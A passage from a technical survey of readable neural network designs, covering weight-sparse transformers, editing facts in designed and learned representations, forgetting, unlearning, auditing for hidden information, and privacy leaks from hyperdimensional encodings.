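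The dense network still restored its inputs more accurately, which supports the view that superposition is useful. But it used all 20 dimensions for every input, while the mixtures used only four or five, and the difference in error shrank as the number of experts grew. A fairer test would give both networks the same amount of computation per input. If the result holds for real language models, a design that companies already use may reduce superposition somewhat as a side effect. Researchers would still have to find the features within each expert.

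### Code, sparsity or hardware

Some of the extra compute that weight-sparse transformers need is due to the chips they run on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on anything irregular. Scattered zeros break up the blocks, so multiplying by all the zeros is usually faster than skipping them, unless fewer than about 1% of the weights are nonzero. In the sparsest models, skipping the zeros would cut the number of operations to a thousandth and the operations per second to about a sixteenth, so a trained model could in principle run about 60 times as fast.

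Sparsity would speed up training much less. Each training step needs three large matrix products per layer, and one of them calculates how every weight should change, including those that are now zero, because any of them might need to become nonzero again. Unless someone finds a shortcut for this product, skipping zeros in the other two can make training at most three times as fast. Gao and colleagues think such shortcuts may exist, but they expect sparse models to remain less efficient than dense ones even on specially designed chips, which would need extra wiring to route individual weights.

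Hardware matters much less for the ParityTransformer, but nobody has measured separately how much capability it loses from its fixed dictionary and how much from its limit on active features.

Steerling doesn't separate the two either, but it suggests that making a list of concepts complete may require a larger sacrifice than naming them. Naming tens of thousands of concepts and letting the model learn their vectors added about 4% to its size. Requiring the concepts to account for the whole state reduced capability so much that its designers dropped the requirement. The other designs fit this pattern, since the sacrifice grows from Steerling's incomplete list at one point in the model, to the ParityTransformer's complete lists at every feed-forward block, to readable connections throughout a weight-sparse transformer. But the designs differ in many other ways, and three cases aren't enough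 to establish a rule.

The largest of these models has 8 billion parameters, so all of this evidence comes from models well below the frontier. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to use their method to train a frontier model or fully explain one. They hope instead to build a series of readable models up to the level of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, and to look in larger models for the circuits they find in the readable ones.

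## Editing and auditing a state whose code is known

A readable state is worth some lost capability only if people can use it, for example to correct a mistake or check for something that shouldn't be there. With a designed code, they can calculate beforehand how a correction will affect the rest of the state.

### Moving the capital to Lyon

Suppose a state describes France with five pairs in the multiply-add-permute code, using vectors of 4,096 signs:

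**x** = **capital** ⊙ **Paris** + **currency** ⊙ **euro** + **language** ⊙ **French** + **continent** ⊙ **Europe** + **anthem** ⊙ **Marseillaise**

To move the capital to Lyon, subtract one pair and add another:

**x**′ = **x** − **capital** ⊙ **Paris** + **capital** ⊙ **Lyon**

This is exactly the vector the designer would have written if Lyon had always been the capital. Asking for the currency now gives

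**currency** ⊙ **x**′ = **euro** + (**currency** ⊙ **capital** ⊙ **Lyon**) + three other interference terms

Before the edit, the bracket contained **Paris** instead of **Lyon**. The signal for **euro** is still 4,096, and one noise term has replaced another of the same typical size. The score of **euro** typically shifts by about 90, or 2%, so cleanup still returns the right answer. Interference doesn't build up with repeated edits, because even after a thousand of them the state is still the exact sum of its current pairs. The same holds for holographic reduced representations. Their unbinding is approximate, but the edit uses only binding, which is exact.

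The old pair has to be in the state, though, so the editor should query the state first. If the capital was stored as Marseille, subtracting Paris doesn't remove Marseille, and a query for the capital then returns Marseille and Lyon with equal scores.

### What rounding does to the edit

Many designed codes round the sum to signs, which makes the subtraction inexact. With five pairs, each pair agrees with the rounded state in about 69% of positions, so it scores 1,536 instead of 4,096, and subtracting a whole copy of the old pair removes too much. The table shows the expected scores.

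| Pair | Rounded state | After the edit | After rounding again | Correct rounded state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **capital** ⊙ **Paris** | 1,536 | −2,560 | −1,280 | 0 |
| **capital** ⊙ **Lyon** | 0 | 4,096 | 2,816 | 1,536 |
| Each other pair | 1,536 | 1,536 | 768 | 1,536 |

Rounding the state again after an edit halves the score of every pair that the editor wanted to leave alone. After five such edits, a pair that none of them targeted scores 48, below the typical noise of 64.

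A smaller edit, which subtracts 0.375 of the old pair and adds 0.375 of the new one, gives the right average scores, but rounding cancels it completely. Every entry is +1 or −1 and changes by at most 0.75, so no sign flips. The correct new state differs from the old one in about 19% of its signs. These are in positions where the other four pairs tie, so the editor can't find them without knowing those pairs too. The safe method is to read out all five pairs, change one and write the state again, but this works only if the list is complete and correct.

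Normalisation, which scales the sum to a standard length, does less harm. Scaling a sum of five pairs to the length of one codeword multiplies each pair by about 0.45. An editor who knows this factor can scale the edit to match, but one who has to estimate it from the old pair's score will typically be wrong by about 3%, which leaves a trace of Paris in the state.

An edit to a nested record can still be exact. If the record for France fills the role **first**, one subtracts **first** ⊙ **capital** ⊙ **Paris** and adds **first** ⊙ **capital** ⊙ **Lyon**. But if the designer rounds at every level, the scores shrink quickly. With five items at each level, a fact scores 576 at the second level, 216 at the third and 81 at the fourth, where it is barely above the noise. Changing the fact properly then means rebuilding every level above it.

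### Edits along learned directions

Removing a feature from a trained network's state is also a subtraction, but taking out "December" lowers the reading of "Christmas" every time. In a random codebook, the shift in another symbol's score is as likely to be up as down. Cleanup then removes that shift, whereas a trained network usually has no cleanup step. Ivanov and colleagues cite several studies in which steering a model on one concept unintentionally shifted others.

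Such edits can still work well, as McCoy and colleagues showed by moving words between roles in GPT-OSS, and Mack and colleagues by changing features in the ParityTransformer. Both groups had a good estimate of the code or had built it in. But all these edits last only for the text the model is processing. The next time it processes text about France, it computes a new state from the same weights and again represents Paris as the capital.

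### Facts in the weights

Changing a fact permanently requires changing the weights. (The Backpack model makes this easier for word meanings, because its sense vectors are weights.) Much of a language model's factual knowledge seems to be in its feed-forward blocks. The first matrix in a block turns the state into a vector called a key, and the second matrix, *W*, turns the key into a value, which the block adds to the residual stream. For example, *W* might turn the key at "France" into a value that helps the model produce "Paris".

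If all the keys were perpendicular, *W* could be a plain sum of outer products of values and keys, as in a tensor product representation, and replacing one fact would leave the others untouched. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what happens when they aren't. They analysed ROME, a widely used editing method that makes *W* map one key *k*ₑ to a new value while disturbing other facts as little as possible. The output for another key *k*ⱼ then changes by

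*p* × (new value − old value), where *p* = (*k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ⱼ) / (*k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)

The matrix *C* describes how the model's keys vary, so *p* measures the overlap between two keys after evening out that variation. The other fact doesn't change if *p* is 0, and changes as much as the edited one if *p* is 1.

Hu and colleagues calculated *p* for every pair among 128 subjects in eleven models, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some that weren't. Larger models generally had less overlap. They concluded that superposition is the fundamental reason models break down after dozens or hundreds of edits.

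Their most striking example may have a simpler cause. In the first layer of four models, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had a *p* above 0.95, so changing Mayakovsky's native language to French also changed Bukovsky's. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" were similarly linked. The key comes from the last token of the name, and both names in each pair probably end in the same token. In GPT-J, where *p* was 1.00 for both pairs, the first feed-forward block receives input only from the current token, so identical last tokens must give identical keys. This is interference, but it doesn't show that the model stores unrelated facts together because it lacks room to separate them.

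### Thousands of edits

Later work shows that much of the breakdown comes from how the editing methods update the weights. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3 8B still worked after 10,000 edits made all at once, but failed after 2,000 made one at a time. They derived a rule for making edits one at a time that keeps a running record of all the keys so far and gives the same weights as a single joint edit. They also proved that the size of the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits under the simplest older rule, but stays below a fixed limit under theirs.

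With this rule, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer for 91.3% of facts after 10,000 edits, and its score on a general knowledge test was 70.5%, down from 72.5% after the first 1,000. The models had no less superposition than before, so superposition alone can't explain the collapse. But only 49.0% of the edits carried over to rephrased questions, and the model kept its original answer on only 8.8% of unrelated prompts. Interference between keys could well explain this last figure, which was already down to 11.3% after 1,000 edits.

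*BetaEdit* (2026) provides more direct evidence that overlapping keys matter. Its method can make 10,000 edits if each one uses the key at the subject's name. When the edits used the key at the prompt's last token, often a common word such as "is", only 54.7% of them worked on Llama 3 after 300 edits. After 2,000 edits, the model was effectively ruined.

Damage doesn't always increase steadily with the number of edits. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the share of unrelated facts that survived fell from 100% after one edit to about 67% after ten, then recovered slightly to about 73% after a hundred.

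*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that if features point in almost perpendicular directions, edits can't be both perfectly local and perfectly general beyond a certain number. A general edit has to work for many phrasings with different keys, so it has to affect a whole region of possible keys. That region overlaps with the keys of other facts. The theorem still allows much better methods than today's.

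A readable state would help an editor see which fact the model has retrieved and whether an edit to the weights had the intended effect. It wouldn't separate the keys, though. To do that, the designer would have to store the facts themselves in a designed code, as in the record for France, and have the model look them up.

### Forgetting

Ordinary training can also do damage, since a network that learns a second task often gets much worse at the first. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) explains this through changes to the vectors that represent features. New training can turn a feature's vector towards others, increasing their overlap, or shrink it, which the paper calls fading. Either change can make the feature harder to recover. Even if the feature stays readable, the later layers may still be tuned to its vector's old direction or strength. Retraining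 those layers can fix this last problem.

One test of the idea used a toy model that learned five tasks in turn. The model forgot the most when every feature was active in every task but useful in only one, because training on a new task then moved the old features and did not reward keeping them readable. When each task had its own features, training a one-layer model on a new task did not move the old ones. Deeper models forgot more in both cases.

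The results were different in a real image network. Masip and colleagues trained a vision transformer on five pairs of image classes, one pair after another. It got worse at the earlier pairs. Its main features had mostly faded, and they overlapped little more than before. Rebuilding the classifiers to match the changed vectors restored accuracy for the first pair but hardly helped with the others, so misaligned readouts weren't the main problem. The features overlapped more in a version where the network had to tell all the classes apart.

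Superposition can contribute to forgetting, but there is only weak evidence that it is the main cause. By Masip and colleagues' measure, a fading feature loses its share of the space only if other features overlap with it, so superposition has at least an indirect role. A fixed codebook would stop directions from drifting together, but later training could still make the network write an old symbol more faintly or ignore it.

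### Removing a training example

In one kind of model, a designed code does make the learned knowledge easy to edit. The language classifier described earlier is an example, and Khaleghi, Imani and Rosing (2020), in *Prive-HD*, describe the same design for images and speech. If **h**₁, **h**₂ and so on are the encoded examples of a class, the class vector is

**c** = **h**₁ + **h**₂ + **h**₃ + …

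Subtracting **h**₂ makes the classifier forget example 2, leaving exactly the classifier that training without that example would have produced. Removing an example from an ordinary neural network is harder, because each example affects how training responds to all the later ones.

Exact forgetting is easy only for the simplest training method. To improve accuracy, designers often go through the examples again. Whenever the classifier gets one wrong, they add it to the correct class's vector and subtract it from the vector of the class the classifier chose. One example may therefore change several class vectors, more than once, and affect which other examples the classifier gets wrong. Subtracting one copy of the example leaves those effects in place. Rounding the class vectors causes the problem described above for France, but rounding each example before adding it does not.

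*Low Compute Unlearning via Sparse Representations* describes a case between these classifiers and ordinary networks. Its network passes information through a bottleneck of discrete codes. On four image datasets, the researchers made it forget a whole class of images with negligible damage to the others. Forgetting a single person's picture is harder because other pictures of the same class are likely to use the same codes.

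### Which symbols are active?

An auditor checks a system that someone else built, and may have reason to suspect that it uses information it shouldn't. If the codebook is known, the obvious first step is to list the active symbols. Even a correct list can leave out information encoded in the strengths of the symbols.

Researchers have studied this problem, called leakage, in the concept bottleneck models described in the first section. Suppose such a model has to tell tigers from zebras, and its only concept is "striped". Both animals are striped, so the concept is useless for the task. But the model could learn to output 0.9 for tigers and 0.7 for zebras. An auditor would read "striped" both times, while the next layer could tell the animals apart perfectly. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leaked information about the task, as in this example,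 from leaked information about other concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that leakage also makes edits less reliable, because changing the concept's value may change the leaked information too.

Rounding each concept to yes or no prevents this kind of leakage, if the concepts are also trained separately from the task. Cleanup does the same for a designed code, since it replaces both 0.9 of **striped** and 0.7 of **striped** with the same stored vector. But if the whole system is trained together, it could still learn to switch on an irrelevant symbol as a signal.

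Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is worth having. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so forbidding leakage makes a model less accurate. For example, a model without leakage can't reliably recognise reptiles if its list omits "scales". In this view, leakage is benign if the model still responds correctly when a person sets the concepts by hand, and designers can train models to do this. This is a good argument for a doctor who wants accurate predictions and the ability to correct them, but it is less helpful to an auditor, who wants to know everything that influenced the decision.

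### Is there anything else in the state?

The next check is to subtract every listed symbol, at the right strength, and look at what is left. For the unrounded record of France, subtracting the five pairs leaves zero in every position. If the record held a sixth, unlisted pair, the subtraction would leave a vector of 4,096 entries, each +1 or −1, which would be easy to detect.

The check is much weaker if the network can use symbols at any strength. A codebook with more vectors than dimensions usually spans the whole space, so every state, including one with a hidden message, equals some weighted sum of codewords. Finding nothing outside the codebook therefore means very little unless the auditor also limits how many symbols may be active. With such a limit, the sum nearly always leaves a remainder, and the auditor has to decide whether it matters.

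An experiment at Anthropic suggests that a small remainder can matter a great deal. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried to make a transformer's neurons easier to interpret by changing its activation function to one they called SoLU. It keeps a large value on a single neuron but shrinks a pattern spread over many. For example, the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 on four neurons stay almost the same, while the values 1, 1, 1 and 1 each drop to ¼. During training, this favors putting each feature on its own neuron.

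SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a step called LayerNorm, which rescales values to a standard size, restored their performance. In blind tests, people could quickly find a meaning for 60% of the neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models, though the gain was smaller in the largest models.

But LayerNorm also enlarges the spread-out patterns that SoLU has shrunk. Elhage and colleagues found evidence that the models used this to keep some features in superposition, at values so small that a reader would overlook them. They still considered SoLU an improvement because it made more neurons understandable. This is a concern for auditors, because making those neurons clearer may have made the remaining features harder to find.

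Some designs have a separate channel for information that their named concepts don't cover. In their survey of readable language models, Gao and colleagues describe one such design, CB-LLM, which adversarially trains this channel to contain no information about the named concepts. This makes edits to the concepts more reliable, but an auditor still has to find out what the other channel carries.

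### Does the symbol still mean the same thing?

A fixed vector doesn't guarantee a fixed meaning. Margeloiu and colleagues, in a study reviewed by Espinosa Zarlenga, examined which parts of a picture affected each concept in a bottleneck model. They found that a model can predict a concept accurately without relying only on the relevant part of the picture. For example, it might predict "black wings" from the shape of the beak if the two always go together in its training pictures. An auditor who tested the symbol on similar pictures would find no errors. The mistake would appear only with a bird that has that beak but doesn't have black wings.

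The auditor therefore needs test inputs that separate properties which usually occur together, and has to repeat the tests whenever the developer trains the model further. In the vision transformer that Masip and colleagues studied, the main features of earlier tasks stayed active during later ones, but the set of classes they helped to predict changed considerably, which someone who checked only for activity would have missed. Symbols are sure to keep their meanings through further training only when a fixed rule writes them, as in the language classifier, where the vector for each letter sequence never changes.

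A symbol with a stable meaning may still play no part in the network's decision, so the auditor also has to change the symbol and check whether the output changes. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels, from the claim that a feature is present in a state to the claim that it explains the network's computation. Finding a symbol in a codebook supports only a claim near the bottom of this ranking.

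### What anyone with the codebook can read

An auditor isn't the only person who can use a codebook. Khaleghi and colleagues show that a common way of encoding pictures for hyperdimensional classifiers provides no privacy at all. It gives each pixel position *m* a random vector **b**ₘ, multiplies it by the pixel's brightness *v*ₘ and adds up the results to get **h**. A single dot product then recovers each pixel:

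*v*ₘ ≈ (**h** · **b**ₘ) / D

For a handwritten digit with about 100 bright pixels and vectors of 10,000 entries, the typical error is about a tenth of full brightness. Digits reconstructed this way were clearly recognisable. Anyone who intercepts an encoded picture on its way to a server can reconstruct it in the same way.

A class vector reveals less by itself, because decoding it gives roughly the average of its examples. But someone with two versions of a classifier, one trained with a certain example and one without, can subtract one from the other and decode the difference. If a hospital deletes a patient's record at their request by subtracting it exactly, anyone with copies of the classifier from before and after can recover the record.

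The standard defence is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to hide whether any one example was in the training data. The noise must be proportional to the length of an encoded example. With 200 input values and 10,000 entries, that length is about 1,400, and Khaleghi and colleagues found that the noise required would destroy the classifier's accuracy. Rounding each entry to its sign reduces the length to 100. On a speech recognition task, a classifier using rounded examples was still 93.1% accurate before any noise was added.

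Keeping the codebook secret offers limited protection. *Explainable Differential Privacy-Hyperdimensional Computing for Balancing Privacy and Transparency in Additive Manufacturing* (2024) warns that an attacker can train a model to turn encoded vectors back into the original data, even when the encoding is nonlinear. The attacker needs examples of inputs paired with their vectors, but not the codebook.
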